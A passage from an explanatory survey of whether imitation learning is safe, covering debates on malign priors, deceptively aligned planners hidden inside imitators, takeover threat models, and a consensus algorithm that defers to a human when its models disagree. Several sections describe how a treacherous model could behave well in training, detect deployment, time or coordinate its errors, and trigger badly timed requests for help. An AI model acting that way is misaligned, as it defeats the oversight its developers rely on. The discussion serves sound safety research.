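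He also estimated how hard it would be to catch a dishonest imitator. Suppose the group sends a quadrillion messages, and a hostile system could corrupt the result by giving each of a billion chosen messages a one-in-a-million chance of being replaced with its own. About 1,000 messages would change. For each chosen message, the system would move only a millionth of the probability away from what the real person might write, so comparing its predictions with a real person's message would give almost no evidence against it. Yudkowsky calculated that a million comparisons would shift the odds by a factor of only 2.7, and that it would take seven million to reach 1,000 to 1. Each comparison needed a person to think for a day, so seven million would require about 19,000 years of human thought.

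Christiano replied that under plausible assumptions a small, fixed number of comparisons would probably be enough for each bad predictor. He agreed that perfect imitation was implausible but said his approach didn't depend on it. In his view, misalignment comes from "specific optimization pressures", so imitators that "mess up all over the place" could still be safe if nothing inside them was pursuing the wrong thing. To make sure of that, he wanted a smarter overseer with access to the weaker system's reasoning, and ways to find the situations where a system was likely to behave worst. He regarded both as hard problems, and said he would be largely convinced he was doomed if either were proved impossible.

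In Yudkowsky's argument, the errors are dangerous because an intelligent system chooses where they occur. If the 1,000 replacements instead fell on random messages, and each was an ordinary mistake, most would probably do little damage. He and Christiano disagreed about whether training an imperfect imitator has to involve such a system.

*Imitation learning considered unsafe?* describes how a harmful planner could arise without any hostile intent. Krueger argues that a flexible model that favours simple explanations should come to approximate the process behind human decisions, which includes planning. The model is unlikely to learn this process exactly. It may leave out limits on how far ahead a person plans and how much they care about any one outcome, and the resulting planner could have dangerous aims of its own.

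Krueger does not say when the missing limit would affect the imitator's behavior, but the argument works only if it matters mainly when stakes are high. Someone who plans a week ahead and someone who plans without limit might answer an email the same way, but they would differ over an opportunity with large and lasting benefits, such as a chance to gain permanent control of a company's computers. If the training data contain few such opportunities, they provide little evidence of the limit, and the imitator's error appears when the opportunity arises. If people often pass up long-term gains in the data, the limit should be easier to learn. Cohen and Hutter object that human planning is easy to distinguish from unlimited planning.

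*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* presents limiting how far ahead a system plans as more promising than making it search less hard. Under such "myopic" training, developers never adjust a system based on outcomes beyond a set time. This wouldn't solve the problem Krueger raised, because behaviour cloning already scores each prediction without regard to its later consequences. The planner he described gets its long horizon from a mistaken inference about people. He was unsure how much the problem mattered, and acknowledged that the approximation might be good enough, that mistakes in imitation might be relatively harmless, or that developers could choose models that can't easily represent a planner.

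### Hypotheses that predict well until it matters

Christiano's 2016 argument concerns an ideal predictor that uses the universal prior (or Solomonoff prior). It treats its data as the output of an unknown computer program. Each extra bit in a program's length halves its initial weight, and programs lose weight when they predict badly. *Some problems with making induction benign, and approaches to them* connects the argument to imitation through the example of a person who thinks for a year in a sealed room while people outside use the predictor to learn what that person will write.

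Some short programs simulate whole universes. *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* cites Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells governed by a few simple rules, to suggest that a rich world might need little code. Intelligent beings could evolve in a simulated universe and realize that someone elsewhere might use its output to make predictions. They could make the output match that person's data, so that their program kept its weight in the predictions, and then give a false prediction at a moment they chose. In the comments on *Response to what does the universal prior actually look like*, Christiano granted that data would eventually refute such a hypothesis, but "not until a critical prediction that we wanted to influence".

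The timing of the errors follows from the beings' motives. They gain nothing by corrupting a prediction that nobody acts on, so they look for predictors whose users face important decisions, and choose among them partly by how much they value the influence. Christiano thought the attempt could take few resources. If there were only a 1 per cent chance that the beings would decide to make it, their program's weight would fall by a factor of 100, or about 7 bits.

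Michael Cohen objected that beings inside a program can't observe which features of their world it turns into output, so they would be guessing. Christiano replied that they could write their message in many conspicuous places at once, whereas an honest explanation has to pick out one particular camera or recording in a vast world. *Am I confused about the malign universal prior argument* asks how beings inside a program could simulate anyone who uses the universal prior, since no program can compute it. A commenter on *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument* suggested considering only programs of limited length and running time, which makes the prior computable and keeps many of its useful properties. The post itself expresses many reservations but gives the argument some credence, because the ideal predictor doesn't account for having to run on a computer in the world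 it is predicting.

A neural network trained on human text is a long way from this ideal, and according to Cohen and Hutter, Christiano considers his argument only possibly correct for the AI systems people will actually build. The simulated universes are the least convincing part of the argument, but the underlying difficulty doesn't depend on them. As in Cohen and colleagues' theorem, past data can't separate two hypotheses that have always made the same predictions. Researchers also disagree about whether treacherous hypotheses would all err at the same moment or at different ones, which affects how well an imitator could protect itself by consulting the human.

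Hubinger and colleagues' *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019) places the treacherous planner inside the trained model. It considers models that have learned to search for ways to achieve their own objective, which may differ from the one their developers trained them on. Such a model is "deceptively aligned" if it knows enough about the developers' objective to appear to serve that objective better than it actually does.

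Cohen and Hutter describe how an imitator could seek out harmful errors itself, then argue that this wouldn't happen. In their scenario, the model contains a planner that believes training will alter it whenever its output differs from the human's. It therefore imitates the human faithfully during training to preserve its aims, and acts on them once people put the model to use. For the errors to fall at important moments, the planner must be able to tell training from use. It must also care about what happens after training ends, since otherwise it would have no reason to wait.

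The 2019 paper says only that deceptive alignment might happen, and Cohen and Hutter point out that its examples involve reinforcement learning. Hubinger maintains that the argument applies to any training method, including imitation. If he is right, a developer could test a deceptively aligned imitator on any number of decisions before release and find nothing unusual, unless its planner mistook some of the tests for real use.

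## The view that an imitator's errors are mostly harmless

Cohen and Hutter doubt that training an imitator would produce a hostile planner that hid inside it until release, though such a planner could pass any test. Their paper, published in *AI Magazine* in November 2025, argues that an advanced imitator would probably not cause human extinction by any route. No human has ever gained total control over humanity, and very few people who did would let everyone die. An imitator that took control and then allowed extinction would depart from human behaviour in both respects, even though its training pushed it to be indistinguishable from a human. They conclude that any account of how such training leads to extinction needs careful support at every step, and most of the paper argues that six such accounts fail.

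They don't extend this confidence to reinforcement learning agents that plan over the long term, which developers train to be as competent as possible rather than human-like. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023) draws a similar contrast for a different danger, that an AI system will exploit flaws in the helper systems used to train or check it. The paper rates the system's ability to do this as medium for both imitation and reinforcement learning on a learned reward, but the incentive as low for imitation and high for reinforcement learning. A reinforcement learning agent can earn more reward by fooling a flawed scorer, whereas an imitator's loss depends on recordings of what people did.

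### Planners with no reason to act on the world

In one of the six stories, from a 2008 essay by Yudkowsky, an imitator must choose what to attend to and think about to predict people well, so some part of it must make those choices with the goal of predicting accurately. That part might try to take control of the world, because more computers and fewer interruptions would help with almost any goal.

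Cohen and Hutter reply that such a planner may have no reason to think its choices could change anything on Earth, even if it knows a great deal about Earth in order to predict people. During training, each choice affects only the computation that produces the next prediction. Anything that happens after the computation ends comes too late to make that prediction more accurate. The planner can therefore explain everything its past choices did with a simple model that covers only the computation. A model in which its choices also affect the outside world would have to specify how, with no examples to learn from.

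A computation could in principle affect the outside world before it finished, by disturbing the hardware it runs on. But engineers build computers to prevent this in normal use, so the planner is unlikely to find such an effect by accident, and it has no reason to look for one. This argument holds for a planner whose goal ends with the current prediction. If the goal also covered later predictions, the effects of the planner's outputs on the world would be relevant to it.

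In 2023 Yudkowsky argued more briefly that anything able to simulate a person working out how to reach a goal must itself contain that ability. Cohen and Hutter accept that it might, but point out that a planning routine only returns a plan. Given the goal of manufacturing computers by sending emails and spending from a bank account, it would return a list of emails and payments, and no computers would be made until something carried out the list. The imitator uses the routine to predict what a person would do, and the argument doesn't show that it would carry out any other plan. The exception is a routine that plans by choosing what to write into the memory where it stores its answer, since finishing the calculation would then carry out the plan, but no person being imitated plans that way.

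### Mistakes timed from outside

Cohen and Hutter offer a simpler alternative to Christiano's scenario, in which simulated beings feed a predictor accurate data until a moment worth corrupting. The beings have to choose which world's data to copy, presumably by picking at random among worlds that are important and easy to exploit. The alternative hypothesis is that the data came directly from a random world of that kind, with no beings involved. It explains the data equally well with a shorter description, and it contains nobody with a motive to insert mistakes. Leaving out the beings doesn't make the data harder to locate, since they too would have to find the right place in the right world. If the version with the beings were simpler, people should also believe that such beings are behind their own lives.

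Nobody can calculate the lengths of these descriptions, so the reply depends on a judgement about which is simpler. A defender of Christiano could answer that the shortest way to define an "important and exploitable" world may be to describe beings who are looking for one. But both hypotheses seem remote for a neural network trained on human text.

### Why training would remove a planner that only approves

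Deceptive alignment requires only a planner that imitates people during training so that it can pursue its own aims later; it doesn't require simulated universes. Cohen and Hutter first question the beliefs this planner would need. It must believe that it is part of a program running on a computer on Earth, that training will alter it if its output differs from the human's, and that its later outputs will affect the world. These beliefs don't help it predict the next human action. A planner that believed its world ended with the current computation could predict just as well. The deceptive planner must also regard some future version of the network as itself. Physics doesn't settle whether that version is the same planner, and existing planning algorithms work without making this identification.

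Their other objection is that the planner couldn't protect itself from training even if it had these beliefs. To imitate well, the network must contain a part that predicts what a human would do. Suppose first that this human-predicting part and the planner use separate parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. During training, the planner's only useful work is to make sure the human-predicting part does its job and to approve its answer. As they put it, "A rock could do that." The planner must do this every time, because any other output would make the prediction worse and bring a correction.

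Each training step changes the parameters to make the recorded human action more probable. The planner's own parameters, of which there may be millions, would stay unchanged only if the correction to every one were zero. But the planner's only real choice is whether to approve. Refusing makes the prediction worse, and approving still leaves whatever correction the example produces, which is very unlikely to be zero for every parameter. The planner's parameters would therefore change step by step, with nothing to keep them suited to planning. Training could put them to better use, for example in spotting exceptions that the human-predicting part misses, and a fixed "yes" could replace the planner's approval.

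The claim that the corrections won't be zero is a weak point in this argument. If the approval works like a switch that is already fully on, small changes to the planner's parameters don't alter the output, so training on the log loss barely changes them. Other pressures might still weaken the planner. For example, many developers shrink all parameters slightly at each step, which gradually drives any that don't contribute to the predictions toward zero. But this could be slow, and it depends on details of the training method.

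Cohen and Hutter themselves say the argument isn't conclusive, because it depends on how the network is built. If the network uses the same parameters in several places, the planner and the human-predicting part may share some, and training would preserve those because prediction depends on them. The argument still applies to any parameters that only the planner uses, but there might be none. For that case, they compare the imitator to a network trained to name both the subjects of pictures and the artists behind sound recordings. If training continues on pictures alone, that network gradually loses its ability to name artists, even though both tasks use the same parameters. Similarly, they expect an imitator to lose the ability to decide whether to cooperate once a fixed "yes" can replace that decision.

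The comparison is imperfect because planning helps to predict people who plan, whereas naming artists doesn't help to name the subjects of pictures. Training would therefore preserve the planning machinery, and could remove only whatever connected it to aims of its own. Cohen and Hutter say they are much more confident in arguments that don't depend on the network's design. Their case against deceptive alignment is therefore a good reason to doubt that imitation usually produces it, but a weaker reason to rule it out for every design.

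### Krueger's exchange with Cohen

*Imitation learning considered unsafe?* raised the possibility that an imitator would learn a version of human planning without its limits, but conceded that mistakes in imitating people "may be relatively harmless". Cohen and Hutter say the worry confuses two kinds of competence. Someone who spends hours on the wording of a paper is very thorough, but that is far from seizing the world's resources to perfect it. An imitator also has to fit all of its training data, and a model in which people act like people in most situations but plan without limit in a few would be oddly complicated. Developers couldn't accidentally remove this obstacle by training only on optimal actions, because people can't recognise which actions are optimal.

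In an online discussion years earlier, Cohen had asked Krueger to consider every hypothesis of the form "this person plans with superhuman power in pursuit of goal g". For most goals, he said, such a planner would do something drastic, such as taking over the world. The people in the data don't do this, so the data would immediately rule out these hypotheses. A hypothesis in which people plan with human ability but pursue a slightly wrong goal could survive, but Cohen didn't see how that could end in catastrophe. He has also argued that complete indifference to human life would be an extreme error in a model of a person.

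Krueger thought this was a very good argument but hadn't decided how conclusive it was. He was imagining a neural network rather than an ideal reasoner that weighs every hypothesis. A neural network may learn in sudden insights and correct the details afterwards, so it might learn that people plan before it learns how limited their planning is. The period in between would be dangerous.

If developers train the network on recordings and release it only at the end, a planner that exists halfway through training has little chance to act. This period matters more if the network acts while it is still learning, or if the corrections never cover some kinds of situations. Cohen's argument also works only if the data include situations in which a superhuman planner would have behaved differently from the person.

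### How many steps a catastrophe takes

Another reason to expect harmless errors is that large catastrophes are difficult to cause. For example, if taking control of a country required 20 correct steps in order, and an imitator with no such plan had a 0.1 chance of taking each step by accident, its chance of completing all 20 would be 0.1^20, or 10^−20. Even in a quadrillion attempts, the chance of a single success would be about one in 100,000. Random errors also tend to spoil long plans, and people have time to notice and intervene between steps.

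A deletion has no such protection, because a single wrong command could destroy the only copy of a hospital's records. If the imitator gives that command in one of every million opportunities, the chance that it does so at least once in a million opportunities is 63 per cent. Accidents are therefore more likely to cause catastrophes that take few steps, and the argument from competence is much stronger for takeover than for single irreversible acts.

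The figure of 10^−20 also assumes that the steps are independent. If the imitator started following a coherent plan, each step would make the next more likely. Suppose it starts the 20-step plan by mistake once in 1,000 attempts, and then gets each of the remaining 19 steps right with probability 0.9. The chance of completing the plan is about one in 7,400. So the argument also needs a reason to think that an imitator wouldn't have a workable plan to follow.

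Cohen and Hutter reply to another of the six stories, in which an imitator comes to treat its own past outputs as the opening of a tale about a superintelligent machine and continues it. They think this would happen only if someone set it up deliberately. Even then, they argue, the imitator would write what a human author would write. No human author knows how to take over the real world, so although the story could describe a machine taking over a fictional one, it wouldn't contain a plan that worked. The world would be safe even if the author's computer carried out each of the character's actions as the author wrote it.

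No such gap in knowledge protects a database, because thousands of people know the command that erases one, and it appears in manuals, jokes and accounts of accidents. Designers can add protection by requiring more steps, such as confirmation by a second person. If two checks are independent and each fails once in 1,000 times, both fail together once in a million. But two copies of the same imitator are likely to make the same mistake, so using one to check the other may add little protection.

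### How far the argument reaches

Cohen and Hutter are writing about extinction, and their central premise fails for much smaller harms. No human has ever controlled humanity, but people have crashed aircraft, released poisonous gas and wiped the wrong disk. If an imitator did one of these things once, it would look like a human mistake, and only comparing rates could show that the imitator did it more often than people do.

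The argument is also about imitators that are already very good. Cohen and Hutter ask how a system could be clever enough to take over the world yet unable to tell human planning from unlimited planning. The question is fair for takeover, which requires great ability. It has much less force for lesser disasters, because a system needs little skill to delete a folder but may need a good deal to recognize that the folder holds the only copy of its files.

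Another critic, in an online discussion of the paper, disputed the premise, arguing that some people would take control of humanity if they could, and that none has done so because none has been able to. The critic concluded that history contains no evidence of what a person with that much power would do, or of what a faithful imitation of one should do. The critic still thought imitators were probably safe, but because of their lack of such power rather than any good motives. A defender of the paper replied that most people lose interest in more wealth and power beyond a certain point, and that hardly anyone would want humanity to die out.

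The defender's reply is convincing about extinction but much less so about tyranny, because some people have pursued tyranny as far as they could. An imitator might also be more powerful than the person it imitates, since its owners could run thousands of copies at high speed. That extra power weakens the case for the imitator's safety if the case depends on human limits.

A departure from human behaviour may be easy to detect only once it has happened. Anyone would recognise a takeover as inhuman, but to find the fault beforehand, developers would have to put the imitator in the situation that triggers it. Random testing will probably miss a fault confined to very rare situations, however glaring it is. Such a fault would also barely change the log loss, as the earlier calculation about rare wrong actions showed.

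Cohen and Hutter could answer that their case rests on what an imitator learns about people in general, which should carry over to situations nobody tested. That is reasonable, but both also worked on the theorem of Cohen and colleagues, in which even an ideal imitator can't rule out some behaviour that no human would show. The two papers are consistent because such behaviour is improbable, so an imitator that simply samples its actions will seldom show it unless reinforcement learning amplifies the tendency. Together they support the narrow claim that pure imitation is much safer than reinforcement learning built on top of it.

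### Imitators that go on learning

Some critics on AI safety forums doubt that developers will be content with pure imitation. They think an imitator captures a person's knowledge and habits at one time but not how the person learns over weeks and months. Someone who studies a new subject for half a year comes to understand ideas that made no sense at the start. A language model whose parameters stay fixed after training can't learn this way and has to rely on the text it is given.

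One critic illustrated the problem with AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself. The critic imagined training a language model on a record of AlphaZero's progress from beginner to grandmaster (about 2,500 Elo), then asking the model to continue that progress without changing its parameters. The critic was confident that the model would never reach 3,500, far above any human player, although AlphaZero could get there by playing more games. On this view, copying the process by which a player improves is harder than copying the player at one level.

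If the critic is right, a developer who wants a system that can work out new things will have to add another way of learning. The argument for safety then no longer applies, because it relied on training only for human-like behaviour. The same critic imagined an agent that learns Pac-Man from people who are kind to the ghosts, but soon stops being kind to them when it continues to learn by reinforcement with the score as its reward.

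A supporter of imitation replied that better methods could copy people over longer periods, including how they learn, with no other training objective. The supporter thought a future imitator, given the same simulator and about as many games as AlphaZero, could continue its progress. Another participant suggested that a model could write notes for itself and build on them later. The critic answered that notes help only a reader who can understand them. A model that had never seen linear algebra would have to make sense of a whole textbook each time it produced a word, using the same parameters as before, and its own notes would be just as hard to understand. The critic acknowledged that nobody had tried this experiment, so the limits of learning by imitation remain uncertain.

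Developers have been working on continual learning. According to Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said there was some evidence that it was easier than it seemed, and Sholto Douglas, a researcher there, predicted a satisfying solution in 2026. This matters for safety because, according to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break*, operators can delete a stored document in which a system finds harmful information, but nobody knows how to reliably remove a harmful pattern that the system has absorbed into its parameters.

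The case for imitation can still hold if the system keeps learning. A system that learned only from new recordings of people would still be a pure imitator, although tests of an earlier version might no longer apply to it. Learning from rewards would make it partly the kind of agent that Cohen and Hutter consider dangerous. They want regulators to restrict long-term planning agents without heavily burdening imitators. An imitator that gradually became a planning agent would be hard to classify under such a rule.

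## The view that dangerous errors can be bounded by asking the human

If testing can't expose a planner hidden inside an imitator, the imitator could ask for help whenever it might be about to go wrong. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda's *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* describes such an imitator, which never finishes training. It acts alone when its plausible models of the human agree, and otherwise defers to the human. Earlier guarantees for imitators assumed that the task restarts. They apply to a driving system that gets a new car after every crash, but not to one with a single car, or to a sales assistant that can't start again with a client it has offended.

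### Taking the lowest probability

The imitator begins with a list of models of the human demonstrator. Each model is a policy π with a prior weight w(π), and the weights add up to 1. The list can be infinite; for example, it might contain every program that computes a policy in linear time, with more weight on shorter programs. Whenever the human picks an action, the imitator multiplies each model's weight by the probability that the model assigned to that action, then rescales the weights to add up to 1 again. The imitator doesn't update the weights after its own actions, since they aren't evidence about the human.

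The imitator next decides which models to take seriously. It ranks them by weight and keeps a model if its weight is at least α times the combined weight of that model and all those ranked above it. The designers fix α in advance, and a smaller α keeps more models. The probability that the imitator takes action a on its own is the lowest probability that any kept model gives to a:

p(a) = min π(a), over the kept models π.

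When the models disagree, these minimums add up to less than 1. The leftover, θ = 1 − Σ p(a), is the probability that the imitator asks the human.

Suppose one kept model assigns probability 1 to the human archiving a folder, and another assigns probability 1 to the human deleting it. The lowest probability for each action is zero, so the imitator asks the human. An imitator that averaged its models would sometimes delete the folder, even if the second model had only 1 per cent of the weight. Under the minimum rule, a mistaken or treacherous model can lower the probability of an action but can't raise it. So if the kept models include one that describes the human exactly, the imitator is never more likely to take an action on its own than the human would be in the same situation.

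Counting the actions the human picks when asked, any action is at most 1 + θ times as likely as it would be if the human were always in charge, and so at most twice as likely. If the harm c(s,a) is never negative, the imitator's expected harm from its next action is therefore also at most twice the human's. This bound holds however high the stakes are, so it limits how far errors can favour catastrophic actions. It doesn't limit how often the imitator gets into dangerous situations, and the factors for each action multiply over a long run.

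### What the theorems guarantee

The bound depends on keeping the true model. If that model has prior weight w*, it stays among the kept models forever with probability at least 1 − α/w*. Designers therefore need to estimate w* and set α far below it.

A second theorem limits how often the imitator asks. If |A| is the number of available actions, the expected sum of θ³ over all time is at most

S = |A|α⁻³(24/w* + 12).

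Because this sum is finite, the probability of asking, θ, must fall towards zero, but the imitator may never stop asking. If θ were 1/√t at step t, for instance, the cubes would sum to about 2.6, but the imitator would ask about 2,000 questions in its first million steps and keep asking forever.

The theorem that bears most directly on catastrophes, Theorem 5, compares the probability of a bad event under the imitator with its probability had the human acted throughout. The event can be anything that might happen in the first t steps, from one deleted file to a slow financial collapse. Let D be its probability under the human, and I the probability that it happens under the imitator while the true model stays among those kept. The proof shows that

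I ≤ D × exp[(t²S/I)^(1/3)].

The largest I that satisfies this inequality shrinks towards zero as D does. The result also assumes that an action has the same effects whether the imitator or the human chose it.

This theorem needs no upper limit on how bad an event is, unlike the behaviour cloning bounds that cap the loss at each step. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda argue that the worst events are usually ones that people already keep very unlikely. If a person would never let something happen, they might have an arbitrarily good reason. The theorem uses this rarity in place of a measure of harm, so nobody has to list the catastrophes or estimate how bad each would be. It also covers harmless behaviour that happens to be rare, which requires asking the human some extra questions.

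### The travel agency

Cohen, Hutter and Nanda illustrate the imitator with a simulated travel agent who recommends restaurants to three clients. For each request, she specifies whether the restaurant should have many vegetarian dishes, a Michelin star, unfamiliar local specialities and a photogenic setting. Each client wants each feature with probability 1/3, 2/3 or 1. With three possible probabilities for each of the four features and three clients, there are 3^12, or 531,441, possible models of her. A client quits once the recommendations fit some wrong set of probabilities more than 100 times better than the right one, so a client who always wants a star quits at the first restaurant without one.

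With α at 10⁻¹⁴, the imitator averaged about 487 questions per run over 20 runs of 32,768 steps, and no client quit. Most steps contained no request, so a run had only about 12,300 recommendations, of which the human handled about 4 per cent. The imitator was very cautious. At step 1,000 of one run, its most likely model gave one recommendation a probability of about 0.22. Another model it had kept, about four million times less likely, gave the same recommendation 0.11, and the imitator used the lower figure.

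The guarantee is far weaker than this performance. There are 17 possible actions, counting the one for steps with no request, so with equal prior weights S is about 2.2 × 10^50. This makes the limit on questions useless, because the cubes of 32,768 probabilities can't add up to more than 32,768 anyway. For Theorem 5, t²S is about 2.3 × 10^59, and its cube root is about 6 × 10^19. Unless D is below roughly exp(−6 × 10^19), the inequality allows I to be 1, which rules out nothing. Even the rarest sequences of events that can happen in the example have a probability of at least exp(−235,000).

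Even with a less cautious α, set at a hundredth of the true model's prior weight, D would have to be below about exp(−3 × 10^13) for the bound to be useful. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda don't know whether a better proof could remove the cubic dependence on α.

The guarantee is much stronger for things the human would never do. The imitator gives such actions zero probability as long as it keeps the true model, and the chance that it ever drops the true model is at most α/w*, or about one in 190 million here. So however long it runs, the chance that it ever sends a client who insists on a star to a restaurant without one is no higher than that. The 20 runs alone couldn't have shown anything so strong. But real people seldom have a probability of exactly zero for any action, and only the weaker guarantee applies to everything else.

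The general idea has some practical support. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda cite Menda and colleagues (2019), who found that an imitator was more robust when it handed control to the demonstrator whenever an ensemble of imitators disagreed enough. Those experiments, like the earlier theory, used tasks that restart.

### The number of questions

Michael Cohen presented the result in a 2021 forum post, *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*. Inner alignment is the problem of making sure training doesn't select a model with aims of its own. In the comments, Christiano described a case in which the imitator would have to ask an enormous number of questions.

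In one example, an imitator has N equally likely hypotheses about the human, one of which is true, and faces N decisions that could each be catastrophic. On one decision, which the imitator can't identify in advance, all the false hypotheses predict the same catastrophic action and only the true one predicts something else. On each of the other decisions, a different false hypothesis is the only one whose prediction differs from the rest. The hypothesis that differs might always be the true one, so the imitator has to ask the human every time. With 1,000 hypotheses, it asks about 1,000 questions, whereas ten would be enough if each answer eliminated half of the remaining hypotheses.

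The number of questions is inversely proportional to the prior probability of the true hypothesis. Christiano thought this probability was likely to be below 2^(−10^14) for a real person, which would make the number of questions absurdly large. Cohen agreed about this case and said his own bound was worse. But he expected ordinary data to eliminate most hypotheses quickly, since few short programs would correctly predict even one paragraph of human writing. He expected trouble only once the remaining hypotheses could all predict the human and some were erring on purpose.

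Vanessa Kosoy, who works on the mathematics of AI alignment, sketched an algorithm that made this reasoning more precise. It assumes there are two possible actions, 0 and 1, and that every hypothesis predicts one of them with certainty. The true hypothesis has a prior probability of at least δ, and the malign hypotheses have a combined prior probability of at most ε. The algorithm first discards every hypothesis with a prior below δ. At each step, it computes p₀, the total prior probability of the surviving hypotheses that predict 0, and p₁, the total for those that predict 1. It outputs 0 if p₀ exceeds p₁ by more than ε or if no surviving hypothesis predicts 1, and it outputs 1 under the corresponding conditions. Otherwise it asks the human.

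Any action that wins by more than ε would also win without the malign hypotheses, because their combined weight is too small to overturn that margin. Kosoy assumed that an action chosen without them is safe. If the surviving hypotheses are unanimous, the true hypothesis is among them.

Early on, the two sides are nearly equal whenever the algorithm asks, so each answer eliminates about half of the remaining probability. After about log(1/ε) questions, the remaining hypotheses have a combined probability of around ε. There are at most about ε/δ of them, and each further answer eliminates at least one, so the total number of questions is of order log(1/ε) + ε/δ. If ε were one in a million and δ one in a billion (invented figures), the algorithm would ask about 20 questions in the first stage and about 1,000 in the second.

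Christiano accepted that this settled the number of questions for Bayesian predictors and deterministic humans. For people whose choices vary, he expected the number to be of order ε²/δ², because treachery could then consist of small shifts in probability. With the same invented figures, that is a million questions. His main worry was the size of ε/δ, which he thought had a significant chance of being 2^100 (about 10^30) or more. For a model of a person that took a trillion bits to write down, he wouldn't be surprised if an honest version needed 100 bits more than a treacherous one.

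Cohen's best guess was that the honest model would be shorter, because a treacherous one has to work out what the human would do and also decide when to depart from it, so it should contain the honest model as a part. Christiano answered that a part can be longer than the whole, because a short program can work out a longer program and then run it. A description of a clever reasoner that infers what the human is like might therefore be shorter than a direct description of the human. The dispute over Christiano's 2016 argument depended on the same kind of comparison.

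### Whether the errors would coincide

Cohen had another reason to expect fewer questions: some moments matter far more than others, so he expected many treacherous hypotheses to err at the same ones. A single question at such a moment would eliminate all the hypotheses that err there. In Christiano's hard case, they err one at a time, which uses up the human's patience, but Cohen pointed out that no hypothesis benefits from being eliminated to help the others.

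Christiano thought that competent treacherous planners would avoid acting at the same time as many others, because the imitator would be sure to ask then. He argued that with a billion treacherous hypotheses and people willing to answer a billion questions, the harm would be at least as great as that from the billionth-best opportunity for treachery. Cohen replied that the imitator doesn't have to guess when to ask. The hypotheses make their predictions first, and any departure from the true hypothesis creates a disagreement, which triggers a question. A treacherous planner could only give up, or wait in the hope that the operators would later raise α to save themselves trouble.

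Cohen's reply is correct as long as the true model stays among those the imitator keeps and somebody always answers its questions. The timing of the errors then affects how much work supervision takes, but not how safe it is. If people stop answering after a fixed number of questions, as Christiano supposed, timing also affects safety, and errors spread over many moments are more dangerous than errors concentrated in a few.

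Hubinger asked why deceptive models couldn't coordinate by imitating the human perfectly until the true model had dropped out, then erring together. Another commenter considered a case with 10^10 equally weighted models, in which every false one behaves correctly until the same moment and then kills the human. With α at 10⁻⁴, the imitator keeps only 10,000 models, chosen arbitrarily because their weights are tied, so the true model has a one-in-a-million chance of being kept. With α at 10⁻¹¹, the imitator keeps them all, and the attack fails because the true model's prediction differs from the others'. The smaller α could require many more questions to the human, since the bound on questions grows with 1/α³ and is 10^21 times as large at that setting.

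### When asking is itself dangerous

In *Formal Inner Alignment, Prospectus*, Abram Demski (2021) raised five objections to this family of methods, which he called the consensus algorithm. He thought the most serious was that a malign model can still control when the system asks for help. It could make a self-driving car hand over to a person in the middle of an emergency manoeuvre, or prompt a question at a moment when the human is likely to answer badly. The minimum rule prevents a disastrous swerve, but a car that does nothing for two seconds while it waits for an answer might be just as dangerous.

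Theorem 5 excludes this danger by assuming that an action's effects don't depend on who chose it. Kosoy likewise assumed that asking can never make safe behaviour unsafe, and said people should question that assumption. Christiano wondered whether many well-behaved systems might all stop to ask at the same time.

The objection has little force where waiting does little harm. An assistant about to delete a customer's records can usually leave them in place overnight. Designers of a system that drives a car or works in an operating theatre also need an action that is safe for it to take while the question is pending, and the theorems don't provide one. They can't reliably solve this by waiting until questions become rare before giving the system urgent work. Demski pointed out that there may be no computable limit on how long an imitator choosing among arbitrary programs takes to settle on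 the right one, so a question could arise at any time.

### Bayesian learners and trained networks

Hubinger at first thought Cohen had avoided the problem by assuming that the trained model was a perfect Bayesian reasoner. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, explained that Bayesian updating represented the training process, which selects among models. Some of those models could be planners with bad aims, and the algorithm protects against selecting them. But Shah agreed that the work mostly didn't address what makes the problem hard in practice.

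Hubinger accepted the correction and said he was "a lot more excited about this research", but he still believed that most of the danger came from the ways real training differs from Bayesian updating. Developers train a network by gradient descent, which repeatedly makes small changes that reduce the loss. In his view, this finds one model that is easy to reach, whereas the minimum rule needs a set of plausible models that includes the true one. Training several networks from different starting points might not produce such a set. Hubinger cited evidence that networks trained in the same way behave very similarly, and that the differences shrink as networks grow.

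Kosoy saw no sharp division between the two kinds of learning. She expected any effective learning algorithm to approximate Bayesian reasoning well enough to have similar guarantees, though proving them would take work. Random starting points or added noise might yield several plausible networks. She also suggested training a network in artificial environments to predict only when it is confident and to ask otherwise. Mistakes in those environments would do no harm, and developers could measure how often the network made them.

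Hubinger objected that a deceptive network could behave well in the artificial environments and recognise the real world later, for example by checking whether anyone had factored a famous large number. Kosoy answered that if the real world is a typical sample from the same distribution as the artificial ones, the network can't tell them apart. They ended up disagreeing mainly about whether that assumption could ever hold for a useful system.

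Cohen claimed to have solved the problem only for idealised Bayesian reasoning, and agreed that an ensemble of networks might make correlated errors. If every network makes the same mistake, the networks don't disagree, so the imitator doesn't ask the human. Hubinger cited evidence suggesting that shared mistakes would be common, which weakens the case for applying the theorems to present systems.

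### If the true human is not among the models

Cohen, Hutter and Nanda assume that the list of models contains one that matches the human exactly, which is called realizability. They admit that this assumption is often unrealistic, and suggest, without proving it, that if the closest model on the list seldom causes a bad event, the imitator probably seldom will either. Cohen argued that an imitator can be bigger than the human it models. Demski replied that the list would still need an enormous number of models to include an exact copy of a brain.

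Later work on asking for help has mostly kept a version of the assumption. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, give each decision a probability of avoiding catastrophe and multiply these probabilities over the run. They show that, in general, an algorithm either asks its mentor constantly or is almost certain to cause a catastrophe. If the mentor's policy belongs to a class that is learnable in the ordinary sense, their algorithm asks less and less often, and its chance of avoiding catastrophe approaches the mentor's.

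*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025) tests for familiarity instead of disagreement between models. The agent asks for help unless the current situation is close to a relevant one in which it has already asked. An adversary chooses the mentor's policy from a known class. *Learning When Not to Learn* (Plaut, 2025) removes the mentor and lets the agent do nothing when a situation looks unfamiliar. This works when situations come independently from a fixed source, and the results depend on how often very unfamiliar ones arise. If every situation is far from anything familiar, the agent has no safe way to find out where acting would help.

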